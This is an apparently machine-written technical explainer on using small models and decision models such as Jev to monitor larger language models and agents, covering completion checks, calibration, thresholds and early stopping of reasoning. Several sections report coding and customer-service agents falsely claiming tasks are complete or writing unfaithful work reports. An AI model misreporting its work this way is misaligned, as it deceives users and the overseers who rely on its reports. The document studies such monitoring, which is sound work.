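# Small language models as monitors of larger models: detecting finished or uncertain outputs and triggering intervention

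## What a monitoring model does

A monitoring model is a small, cheap language model or classifier that reads a larger language model's output and assesses it while there is still time to intervene. Developers use monitors because the larger model's own signals of completion and confidence are unreliable. The larger model may stop with the task half done, keep reasoning long after it has reached an answer, or give a wrong answer in a confident tone. A second large model or a person could check the output instead, but doing so at every step is usually too expensive. Monitoring with a small model works only when judging the output takes less capability than producing it, which is not always the case.

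Claude Code, a programming agent, has such a monitor built in. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a file editor or a test runner and acting on the results. A developer types /goal followed by a completion condition, such as "all tests in the folder test/auth pass". Suppose the agent edits the login code and then writes that the work is complete without having run the tests. Instead of returning control to the developer right away, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason: met, not yet met, or impossible. The transcript contains no test result, so the model returns "not yet met", and the agent receives the reason as guidance for another turn. The agent then runs the tests, fixes two failures and runs them again.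 The transcript now contains a passing test run, so the small model returns "met" and the loop ends.

### The five parts of a monitoring system

Any system of this kind has five parts: the monitor's input, the timing of its checks, the score it returns, the threshold that turns the score into a decision, and the intervention that follows. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which all five are explicit. Its monitor reads a reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

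A monitor's judgment is limited by the information it receives. The small model behind /goal receives only the transcript and cannot open files or run commands, so it depends on what the agent has included there. Anthropic's *hooks guide* also describes an experimental, more expensive checker that can read files and use tools for up to 50 turns before deciding. SOMA's monitor receives the task and the most recent part of the reasoning, 2,048 tokens in all. Other monitors read hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, which requires access to the model itself.

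The /goal check runs when the agent ends a turn, which according to the guide happens whenever the model finishes responding, "not only at task completion". SOMA checks much more often, pausing the reasoning model about every 256 tokens, at the next line break, to query the monitor. Frequent checks catch problems sooner, but each one adds overhead.

The score can be a yes or no, a verdict with a reason, or a probability. SOMA's monitor returns the probability that a given statement about the trace is true, for example that the reasoning "has reached a final answer and keeps re-verifying it".

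When the small model outputs a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the operator can adjust the threshold for acting on it. SOMA keeps a running total that rises when the probability is above 0.5 and falls when it is below 0.5, but never drops below zero. The system acts when the total reaches a level that the researchers fixed beforehand on practice questions. The threshold should be treated as a separate component because adjusting it can change the result without any change to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which tuning the threshold alone, on a test about unfair terms of service, raised a standard accuracy measure (micro-F1) from 0.50 to 0.75.

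Interventions range from reminding the model, to stopping it or making it retry, to escalation (passing the case to a stronger model or a more expensive check) and handoff to a person. SOMA first inserts a reminder into the reasoning and, if the behaviour that triggered it persists, ends the reasoning and makes the model write its answer. Qian and colleagues require much more evidence for this second step, because the model can ignore a mistaken reminder but cannot undo a mistaken end to its reasoning.

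### Stopping and finishing

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, which stands for no visible text. When it comes up, *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the response is essentially complete. "Complete" here means only that no more text is coming. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives what the probability of this token is, for a text *y* written so far:

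$$P(\text{end} \mid y) = \frac{P(\text{the whole text is } y)}{P(\text{the text begins with } y)}$$

If a model produced the same opening text in 1,000 runs and stopped right after it in 300, the probability of stopping there would be about 0.3. The formula describes where texts of this kind tend to end and has no term for the task.

Length also affects the decision to stop. In experiments for *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), networks trained to predict the end token tracked how much they had already written, in a way that failed on texts longer than those in training. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes translation systems that stop too early and image-captioning models that continue after they have covered everything relevant.

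Commercial interfaces report why a model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons: a natural end, a length limit, a preset stop string, a tool call, a pause in a long tool loop, a refusal, and a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once). Only the natural end suggests that the output is finished, and even then the response can be empty. If a developer's program keeps inserting user text after each tool result, the model may continue the pattern by ending its turn after a tool result without writing anything.

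Agents usually stop with a claim about their work, but in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) a report that a step was complete was, on average, little evidence of success. The study gave nine leading models 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which every step built on the agent's own earlier code. Tests that were mostly hidden from the agent graded each step. Lack of time explained few failures, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. Steps with such a report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. This failure rate differed widely between models, and was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

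On other tasks, an agent's claim of success is much more reliable. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot arm, 54 of the 55 success claims by the agent running the model Astra were correct. An agent can also reach its goal and fail to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that move through an environment and must report when they have finished. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but never reported finishing in 201 of them, usually continuing to navigate instead. An operator therefore has to measure how well an agent's reports of completion match its actual results for each model and each kind of task.

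### Finished, uncertain, wrong

Finished, uncertain and wrong are separate properties of an output, and a monitor built to detect one may be useless for detecting the others. An output is finished when the work is complete, uncertain when the available evidence, including the model's own probabilities, supports it only weakly, and wrong when it conflicts with the facts.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a real exchange in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that 10 of 10 items were in place and that the feature worked end to end. The developer's next message was an error report showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. The agent's reply was finished, showed no doubt and was wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls an agent's false claim to have completed a task "false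 success". In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

An agent that writes "I'm unable to apply that override" has finished its message but not its task, and the message may be entirely accurate. A model uncertain between two answers may still pick the right one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that even successful work can be reported inaccurately. The study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions. That figure is the share of unfaithful reports, not the share of failed tasks.

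The distinction matters because only some of these things can be detected from text. Qian and colleagues wrote their monitor's statements about behaviour that is visible in the trace, such as re-checking a settled answer, because correctness is not visible there. A monitor that reads only the airline conversation cannot detect the missing database record. With agents, the questions also tend to overlap. "Finished" in programming usually means that the code works, so a monitor meant to detect completion must also judge correctness, which is harder.

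### How to measure a monitor

Take 100 outputs, of which 20 have the problem that the monitor should find. The monitor flags 24 outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the problem | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that have the problem, here 20%. The detection rate (recall, or true positive rate) is the share of problem outputs that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or about 67%.

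Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Advani counted 616 false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs, a base rate of 6.2%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the monitor from the table would catch about 50 of the 62 false successes in every 1,000 of these runs and flag about 94 of the other 938 runs by mistake. Precision would drop to roughly 35%, so about two in three flags would be false.

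A lower threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so neither rate alone describes a monitor that returns scores. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that the monitor scores a random bad output above a random good one. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so a monitor that ranked 1,440 of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Advani's customer-service runs, no language model judge scored above 0.65, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

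A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 have the problem. Calibration is independent of ranking. A monitor that gave every output in the table a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. One that gave each sound output 0.01 and each bad output 0.02 would rank perfectly, but its scores would not match the observed frequencies. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were the best calibrated in the comparison on medical examination questions, with an average gap of 0.063 between stated and observed accuracy, but that its AUROC was only 0.645 on a set of diagnostic cases.

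### Routing, speculative decoding and offline evaluation

Other techniques also pair models or use one to assess another. Routing chooses a model before any output exists. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) explains that such a router has only the query as input, so it cannot detect a bad answer to a question that looked easy. In a cascade, a smaller model answers first, and the system calls a larger one only if the answer scores poorly. This counts as monitoring, but the monitored model is the smaller one.

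In speculative decoding, the large model checks the small one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those that fit its own probabilities. The output is generated two to three times faster and has the same distribution as the large model's unaided text, so the method does not correct the large model's mistakes. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, contrast this token-level check with their own cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert, which tests whether a whole answer is likely to be correct.

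Offline evaluation happens after the work is over. Developers use language models as judges to compare systems, filter training data and supply rewards for training (*To Jev or Not to Jev*, 2026). An offline judge can be slow, and it often has an answer key, such as the hidden tests of Zeng and colleagues. A monitor has no answer key for a request that a user has just typed, and its score changes what happens next. Developers still need offline evaluation to measure the monitor, because they can't calculate a detection rate without knowing which outputs were bad.

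### From answer scorers to decision models

Letting a machine decline doubtful cases dates back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on optical character recognition. For language models, two lines of work began in 2023. FrugalGPT trained scorers that read an answer and, according to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), determine whether to return it or go on to a more capable model. Llama Guard screened users' prompts and models' replies for unsafe content. In 2025, monitors began to work within the reasoning trace. FlashThink and TrimR used a separate language model at breaks in the reasoning to check whether the reasoning so far was enough, and cut it short if so. Dynasor checked whether trial answers agreed.

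On 14 September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented it as the first of a class of decision models, which return probabilities for fixed answers and write no text. By November, *SO-Arena* (2026) could test 16 such models with openly available weights, from 0.4 billion to 31 billion parameters, alongside closed ones from TypeSafe and OpenAI. Early users mostly ran decision models before a reasoning model, to decide which cases needed it. In SOMA, Qian and colleagues instead queried Jev while the reasoning model was still reasoning.

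## How a small model turns text into a score

Developers build monitors in four main ways. In three, the monitor reads the larger model's text. In the fourth, a hidden-state head reads the larger model's internal activations, which takes almost no compute per check but requires access to them.

| Design | Input | Computation | Output | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict | Task and output as text | The monitor writes an answer token by token | A verdict, often with a reason | Any text interface | Input tokens plus every token written |
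| Single pass | Task and output as text, with coded answers | One run through the monitor | A probability for each answer | The monitor's token probabilities | Input tokens, once per question |
| Trained classifier | Output as text | One run through a small network | A probability for each label fixed in training | Labelled outputs | Labelling and training, then very little |
| Hidden-state head | The monitored model's hidden states | A few thousand multiplications | A probability, if needed at every token | The monitored model's internals, and labelled outputs | Labelling and training, then almost nothing |

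### A verdict in words

The small model behind Claude Code's /goal command works this way, and any model with a text interface can do the same. An advantage is that the monitor can give a reason, which the agent can use in its next turn.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of having a model generate its answer as text. Software has to extract the answer from that text, the developer pays for every generated token, and the model's probability for its answer is usually unavailable or unreliable. According to Almeida's figures, output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, so a monitor that writes long explanations can become expensive.

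A developer can also ask the model to write down a probability. These probabilities tend to cluster on round values, a pattern that *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites from an earlier benchmark. If most outputs receive 0.9 or 0.95, moving the threshold between those two values changes few decisions, if any, while moving it past either value changes a large share of them at once.

### Probabilities from a single pass

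A monitor can also take its score directly from the model's next-token probabilities, without generating text. Deußer and colleagues did this with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B (27.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-E4B (8.0 billion). They assigned each possible answer a single-token code, such as A, B or C, and told the model to reply with only the code. One run of the input through the network (a forward pass) then gives the probability of each code as the next token. The researchers discarded all other tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one (renormalisation).

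Suppose that A stands for "met", B for "not yet met" and C for "impossible", and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.08. The other 0.05 goes to tokens that are not codes. The three codes sum to 0.95, so the renormalised probabilities are:

$$P(\text{met}) = \frac{0.57}{0.95} = 0.60 \qquad P(\text{not yet met}) = \frac{0.30}{0.95} \approx 0.32 \qquad P(\text{impossible}) = \frac{0.08}{0.95} \approx 0.08$$

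Renormalisation hides how much probability the software discarded. Codes with probabilities of 0.057, 0.030 and 0.008 would give the same result, although the model would then almost certainly have written something other than a code. The codes' total probability is therefore worth logging before rescaling. The problem hardly arose in the evaluation by Deußer and colleagues, where the median total was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and the total was at least 0.93 for 99% of questions.

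The probabilities can be condensed into one confidence value. For *K* options, of which the most probable has probability *p*<sub>max</sub>, Jev's documentation gives this formula:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{K\,p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

In the example this is (3 × 0.60 − 1) / 2 = 0.40. The value is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. A top probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.20 with two options and about 0.56 with ten, so a threshold set for one question doesn't carry over to one with more options. The formula also ignores how the remaining probability is distributed, so the confidence in "met" would still be 0.40 if "not yet met" and "impossible" had 0.20 each.

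This design requires the monitor's token probabilities, which not every provider returns. For *Typedbench*, a benchmark for decision models, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) could use only providers that do, and they received probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. A developer who runs the model on their own hardware has no such limit. In the evaluation by Deußer and colleagues, Qwen answered all the requests in 17.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly 0.18 seconds per request.

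The resulting number is the probability that a code comes next, not the probability that the verdict is true. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) point out in *Bongard* that this number also reflects the model's prior preferences for particular answer words and option positions in the list.

### A classifier trained on labelled outputs

A developer with enough labelled examples can train a small network to answer one question. The network has one output per label, and training adjusts its weights until the outputs match the labels. Sharma and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small encoder (a network that processes text but does not generate it), on 5,977 computer-generated support tickets. It correctly answered every question about 500 new tickets, including one question on which much larger general models made many mistakes. Rewording the question had no effect because the classifier receives only the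 ticket.

These results overstate how well the design works, because the same program generated the training and test tickets from a limited set of templates. In a parallel test on phishing emails, 273 of the 500 test emails appeared word for word among the 6,000 generated for training, before Sharma and colleagues removed the duplicates. Advani's word-frequency classifier for false success reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, which is a more realistic guide to what a trained classifier can do on real agent transcripts.

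A trained classifier takes very little compute to run. Most of the effort goes into labeling, because someone has to establish which outputs were finished or wrong, and each new question needs a new set of labels.

### A head on the monitored model's hidden states

The designs above all process text that the monitored model has already processed once. A head, which is a small set of trained weights attached to a larger network, can reuse that work. The simplest head takes the hidden states for one token, a list *h* of several thousand numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

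$$P(\text{problem}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. If *h* contains 2,560 numbers, the head has 2,561 weights and each check takes about that many multiplications. The monitored model performs billions to process the same token, so checking at every token is practical. ROM, a detector for reasoning that has gone on too long, is built this way.

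To read the monitored model's hidden states, the developer needs its weights, or at least control of the software that runs it. Commercial interfaces do not normally expose hidden states, so the design is mostly limited to open-weight models and to companies monitoring their own models. A head also works with only one model, because the same position in another model's hidden state has a different meaning. Replacing the monitored model therefore means collecting new examples and training a new head.

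### Jev's questions, price and training

A decision model returns probabilities, as the single-pass design does, and accepts any question that the developer writes into the request, so it needs no labelled examples. Jev takes a state, which is the text or structured data to be judged, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question:

- **Choice** picks one option from a list of up to 255. It returns a probability for every option and a confidence value.
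- **Score** places the state on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 described levels. It returns a probability for each level, their weighted average and a confidence value.
- **Noul** returns the probability that a statement is true. The name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no events, as Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains.

A monitor could ask all three kinds of question about one transcript. A Choice could cover the three /goal verdicts, a Noul could test the statement "the transcript shows a passing test run", and a Score could estimate how much of the request is done, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything). If Jev gave levels 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the score would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.7.

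Jev evaluates each question in a request separately. TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. For example, a developer would replace "Is the task finished?" with separate questions about whether the tests ran, whether they passed and whether the agent addressed each item of the request. Jev gives no reasons for its answers, which makes its errors hard to trace. Willison calls this a regression towards black-box machine learning. In a loop like /goal, Jev could supply the verdict but not guidance for the agent's next turn.

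TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Deußer and colleagues sent 346,009 requests, averaging 630 tokens each, which cost $9.15 in total. A dollar buys more than 11,000 checks of 2,048 tokens, the length that SOMA's monitor reads. The average response took 360 milliseconds, within the 70 to 500 milliseconds that Almeida states. Extra questions add few tokens. A request with 28 yes/no questions about one text used 765 tokens on average, against 559 for a typical text-classification request.

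Almeida calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward. Chat models are usually rewarded for answers that people prefer or that software can verify, but Almeida says Jev's training optimises for calibrated probabilities. TypeSafe has not published the full training recipe or the model's architecture, size or training data. Jev can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so Almeida's claim that it "*can't* hallucinate" is true only in the narrow sense that it cannot return an answer outside the permitted set.

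### Open-weight versions and OpenAI's interface

Within a week of Jev's release, developers were publishing open-weight models with the same kind of interface. Some are wrappers that use the single-pass design, reading answer-token probabilities from an existing language model. Others involve new training, such as Kev, which adds small trained components to Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters.

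Bongard, with 7.09 billion trained parameters, is one of the better documented. An encoder reads the state once, and a decoder then reads each question together with its candidate answers. A marker follows each candidate, and another marker ends the question. The model's hidden states at these markers, *h<sub>i</sub>* for candidate *i* and *g* for the whole question, go into a head that computes a score for each candidate:

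$$s_i = a \cdot h_i + \tfrac{1}{16}\,(B h_i) \cdot (C g)$$

The first term scores the candidate on its own, and the second scores how well it fits the question as a whole. Training sets the weights *a*, *B* and *C*, which total about 1.3 million. For a yes/no question, the model subtracts the score for "false" from the score for "true" and applies the function σ. Scores of 1.2 for "true" and −0.3 for "false" give σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The head reads Bongard's own hidden states rather than the monitored model's, so Bongard can monitor any model that produces text.

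Ding and colleagues trained the head with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The best-known example is squared error. If a statement is true in 70% of similar cases, always answering 1 gives an average penalty of 0.30, answering 0.5 gives 0.25, and answering 0.7 gives 0.21, the minimum. Training therefore discourages exaggerated probabilities. All training took about 85 hours on one graphics processor. Bongard came fourth of 61 systems on DecisionBench, a public comparison, with an accuracy of 78.05%. One training stage taught the model to represent inputs with the same meaning similarly even when their wording differed, which raised accuracy on unfamiliar rephrasings from 75.7% to 85.9%. Ding and colleagues report a median latency of 36 milliseconds for short requests.

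OpenAI followed with its Decisions API in October 2026. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), Willison describes it as very similar to Jev, with the same three types of question, and gives its price as 10 cents per million input tokens. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it is built with GPT-6 Luna and runs up to ten times faster than Luna does through OpenAI's ordinary text interface. It also accepts images, so a monitor could judge a screenshot of an agent's work directly.

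Jev has accepted images since version 1.14. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested that version on 42 image datasets and measured an average accuracy of 80.14%. On multiple-choice questions, the open-weight d3-27B nearly matched it, scoring 80.26% to Jev's 80.49%. The error rate among Jev's more confident answers nearly tripled when the researchers presented the answer options as an image instead of text.

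### Accuracy and calibration on public datasets

Deußer and colleagues converted 37 public datasets into Jev questions, using one fixed template per dataset and no worked examples in the request. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B answered the same requests through the single-pass design. Jev scored higher than the smaller Gemma on all 37 datasets. It scored higher than Qwen on 27, lower on 9 and the same on one. Many of the differences between Jev and Qwen were small. Their confidence intervals were separate on only 11 of the datasets where Jev led, and overlapped on all 9 where Qwen led. A developer who can run a 27-billion-parameter model can therefore get fairly close to Jev on most of these tasks without a specialised decision model.

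Jev was strongest on questions about the gist of a short text, such as whether a film review is positive (96.5% on the IMDB dataset). It did worse at checking content, which a monitor has to do more often. The LLM-AggreFact dataset contains 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. Checking these claims resembles checking a model's answer against its sources. Jev's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, was 78.6%, compared with 76.9% for Qwen, 75.6% for Gemma and 50% for guessing. Jev's result ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% across the eleven sources of the claims, so the average is a poor guide to how it would do on one particular kind of document.

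Results were similar on HelpSteer2, a dataset of model responses with human ratings. The rank correlation between Jev's scores and the human ratings was 0.558 for verbosity, which is visible in the text itself, but only 0.369 for correctness. Language also affected accuracy, which was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde on a reading test with four options per question.

Some of Jev's high scores may come from memorised test questions. On the exam benchmark MMLU, Jev scored higher on subjects that require calculation than on the rest (94.3% against 91.3%), while both open models did worse on those subjects. Jev's result is surprising because it writes no intermediate steps and TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the questions were in Jev's training data, and advise caution about its results on other long-established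 English benchmarks.

The researchers measured calibration using the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into 15 bins by stated probability, took the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. For example, if 600 of 1,000 answers have an average probability of 0.95 and are correct 93% of the time, while the other 400 have an average of 0.70 and are correct 66% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.028. Jev's measured error on Choice questions was also 0.028, pooled over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets, compared with 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Jev's confidence also separated good answers from bad ones well enough that accuracy rose steadily as the researchers set aside the least confident cases.

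Calibration error varied widely between datasets, which the pooled figure does not show. The error was highest, at 0.279, on a dataset of emotions in short messages, where accuracy was also lowest. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, though often only slightly.

Results differed for yes/no questions, where the scores were under-confident. On eight datasets with a single Noul question per request, or one main one, the average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while "yes" was correct in 51.8% of cases. Even this small gap can cause many errors at a fixed threshold of 0.5. On 116 prompts, some of which contained prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions), Jev ranked the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. At the 0.5 threshold, however, it caught only half of the injections, though it raised no false alarms.

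When a request contained many yes/no questions about labels that rarely apply, Jev instead overestimated the probability of "yes", which averaged 0.209 even though "yes" was correct in only 4.1% of cases. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it doesn't account for the fact that a message usually expresses one or two of the 28 listed emotions rather than six. A monitor that checks every transcript for a long list of rare failures would probably have the same problem and produce many false alarms.

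A better threshold corrects much of this. Deußer and colleagues chose a threshold for each question on 1,000 training or validation examples and applied it unchanged to the test data. This raised Jev's score on unfair terms of service (UNFAIR-ToS) from 0.50 to 0.75. Qwen's rose from 0.58 to 0.76, so the remedy is not specific to Jev. For attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, a threshold of 0.85 raised Jev's F1, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.717 to 0.833. On void clauses in German consumer contracts, tuning left F1 unchanged at 0.204. Jev's AUROC there was only 0.784, which means its scores ranked the cases too poorly for any threshold to separate them well.

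### Wording

Almeida states that Jev returns similar answers for similar inputs. Sharma and colleagues tested this with generated cases whose correct answers follow from a stated rule, so that none of the cases could have appeared in the training data. In one task, the model calculates a support ticket's priority by taking the urgency of the issue and adding one point if the customer is angry and one point if it is an enterprise customer. For example, a ticket from a furious enterprise customer who wants an email address changed gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The researchers gave the models the same rule in several ordinary wordings. Jev applied it better than any other decision model in the test, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between wordings. The Kev models' accuracy varied by 12 to 18 points.

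Negation was another weak point. On phishing emails, asking "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" instead of whether the message was phishing lowered Jev's accuracy by 23 points. Accuracy measured with one wording may therefore not hold when the monitor is deployed with another.

Jev was also under-confident on every question in the main calibration test, whereas Deußer and colleagues mostly found slight overconfidence on Choice questions. Both groups used version 1.13.0, so an update cannot explain the difference. Part of it probably comes from mistaken and debatable labels in public datasets, which lower the measured accuracy and make any model look more overconfident. Labels computed from a rule do not contain such errors. The direction of the error has to be measured separately for each question.

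Under-confidence is harmful when software acts on small probabilities. Suppose that missing a phishing email is as bad as 20 false alarms. If the probability of phishing is *p*, letting the email through has an expected loss of 20*p* and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so flagging has the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. This rule is optimal if the probabilities are accurate. But Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

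Missing evidence caused the opposite error. When the researchers removed the line about the customer's status from the tickets, two priority levels fitted equally well, so neither should have scored much above 0.5. Jev still gave its top level 0.89 on average. A monitor is in a similar position when a transcript omits a decisive test result, and a high score then is not evidence that the result was good.

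### Option order

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect a model's answer. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested two versions of Jev, twelve reproductions of it and six generative models on 1,700 difficult exam questions. Each model received every question with its options in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Jev's accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points across the orders, but its individual answers changed much more. With the options reversed, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers, gained 120 and switched from one wrong answer to another on 176 questions.

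Jev 1.14 answered 860 questions correctly at first but got 239 of them (28%) wrong later, raising its total of questions missed at least once over all eight orders from 840 to 1,079. Repeating the questions in the original order produced far fewer such errors, so random variation between requests explains only part of this. The gap was clearest in the reproductions, which gave the same answer in 92% to 100% of cases when the order stayed fixed but lost 23% to 64% of their initially correct answers when it changed. Four of the six generative models kept more of their correct answers than Jev did.

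These were graduate-level and legal questions with up to 32 options, and a monitor choosing among three verdicts has an easier task. But the effect persisted on a set with only four options. A majority vote over several orders helped Jev only modestly, and Song and colleagues found that even unanimous answers were often wrong.

### Coherence

The probabilities a model gives for yes/no questions can be inconsistent, even though there are no options to reorder. For example, the probabilities that a task is finished and that it is not finished should sum to one. Li and colleagues tested such relations on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not.

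Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. The gap was 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B when it stated its probabilities in writing and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the first token. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's first-token probabilities rejected both the statement and its negation. A single-pass monitor built this way could therefore answer "no" to both "is it finished?" and "is it unfinished?". The comparison covers one model and two kinds of text, and other models may behave better.

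Jev's contradictions were smaller but systematic, at about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. When Jev was asked about the three labels one at a time, their probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1, and the yes/no probability for a label differed from its probability in a Choice question by about 0.09. The contradictions were largest where Jev was uncertain, which is also where a threshold is most likely to be. If Jev returned 0.55 for "the task is finished" and 0.51 for "the task is not finished", software with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the agent under one phrasing and send it back to work under the other. Li and colleagues found these contradictions without using correct answers, so a developer can run the same check on unlabelled transcripts before choosing a question.

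## Detecting that a chain of reasoning has finished

A reasoning model often reaches its answer long before it stops reasoning. It then repeats the derivation, tries a second method or plugs in numbers to check the result, usually after a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Researchers call this overthinking. Qian and colleagues give an extreme example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked to simplify a trigonometric expression. The model reached the right answer, cot *x*, and confirmed it several times. It then made an arithmetic mistake while checking the result at one value of *x*, concluded that its algebra was wrong and started again. It finally answered cot *x* after 21,665 tokens, compared with 1,120 tokens when it ran under a monitor.

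*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model used a median of 2,700 tokens per problem on AMC23, a set of competition problems, although it could typically have given the right answer after 830.

Extra checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) stopped a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning at different points on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. On about 75% of the problems, the model gave the right answer from at least one early stopping point, and it solved a few problems only when stopped early. Stopping every problem at its best point would have saved 40% of the computation and raised accuracy by 11%. Finding those points required the answer key, which a monitor does not have, so it must rely on some other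 sign that more reasoning will not help.

### Trial answers

One way to find out whether a model has an answer is to interrupt its reasoning and prompt it for one. Yang and colleagues' method, DEER, does this whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait". DEER replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer. DEER then averages the probabilities the model assigned to that answer's tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise, DEER deletes the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning from where it was. In the first tests, on four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER shortened the reasoning by 31% to 43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

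Fu and colleagues' system, Dynasor, relies on agreement between the model's successive answers instead of on confidence. About every 64 tokens, it inserts "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and records the answer the model gives. It ends the reasoning once enough of the latest answers match, ignoring any that contain "wait" or "hmm".

Both signs can settle on a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues accept this, because their method predicts only that further reasoning would not change the answer, whether or not the answer is right. An example from Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, shows how hard the rule is to set. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks for Allen's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and trial answers along the way were as follows:

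| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer of 99 is Allen's present age. A rule that stops at two matching answers would stop after 128 tokens and return 99. Waiting for three would return 109, but only after 1,024 tokens. That would save 36 tokens of reasoning, but the trial answers, at four or five tokens each, would use up most of the saving.

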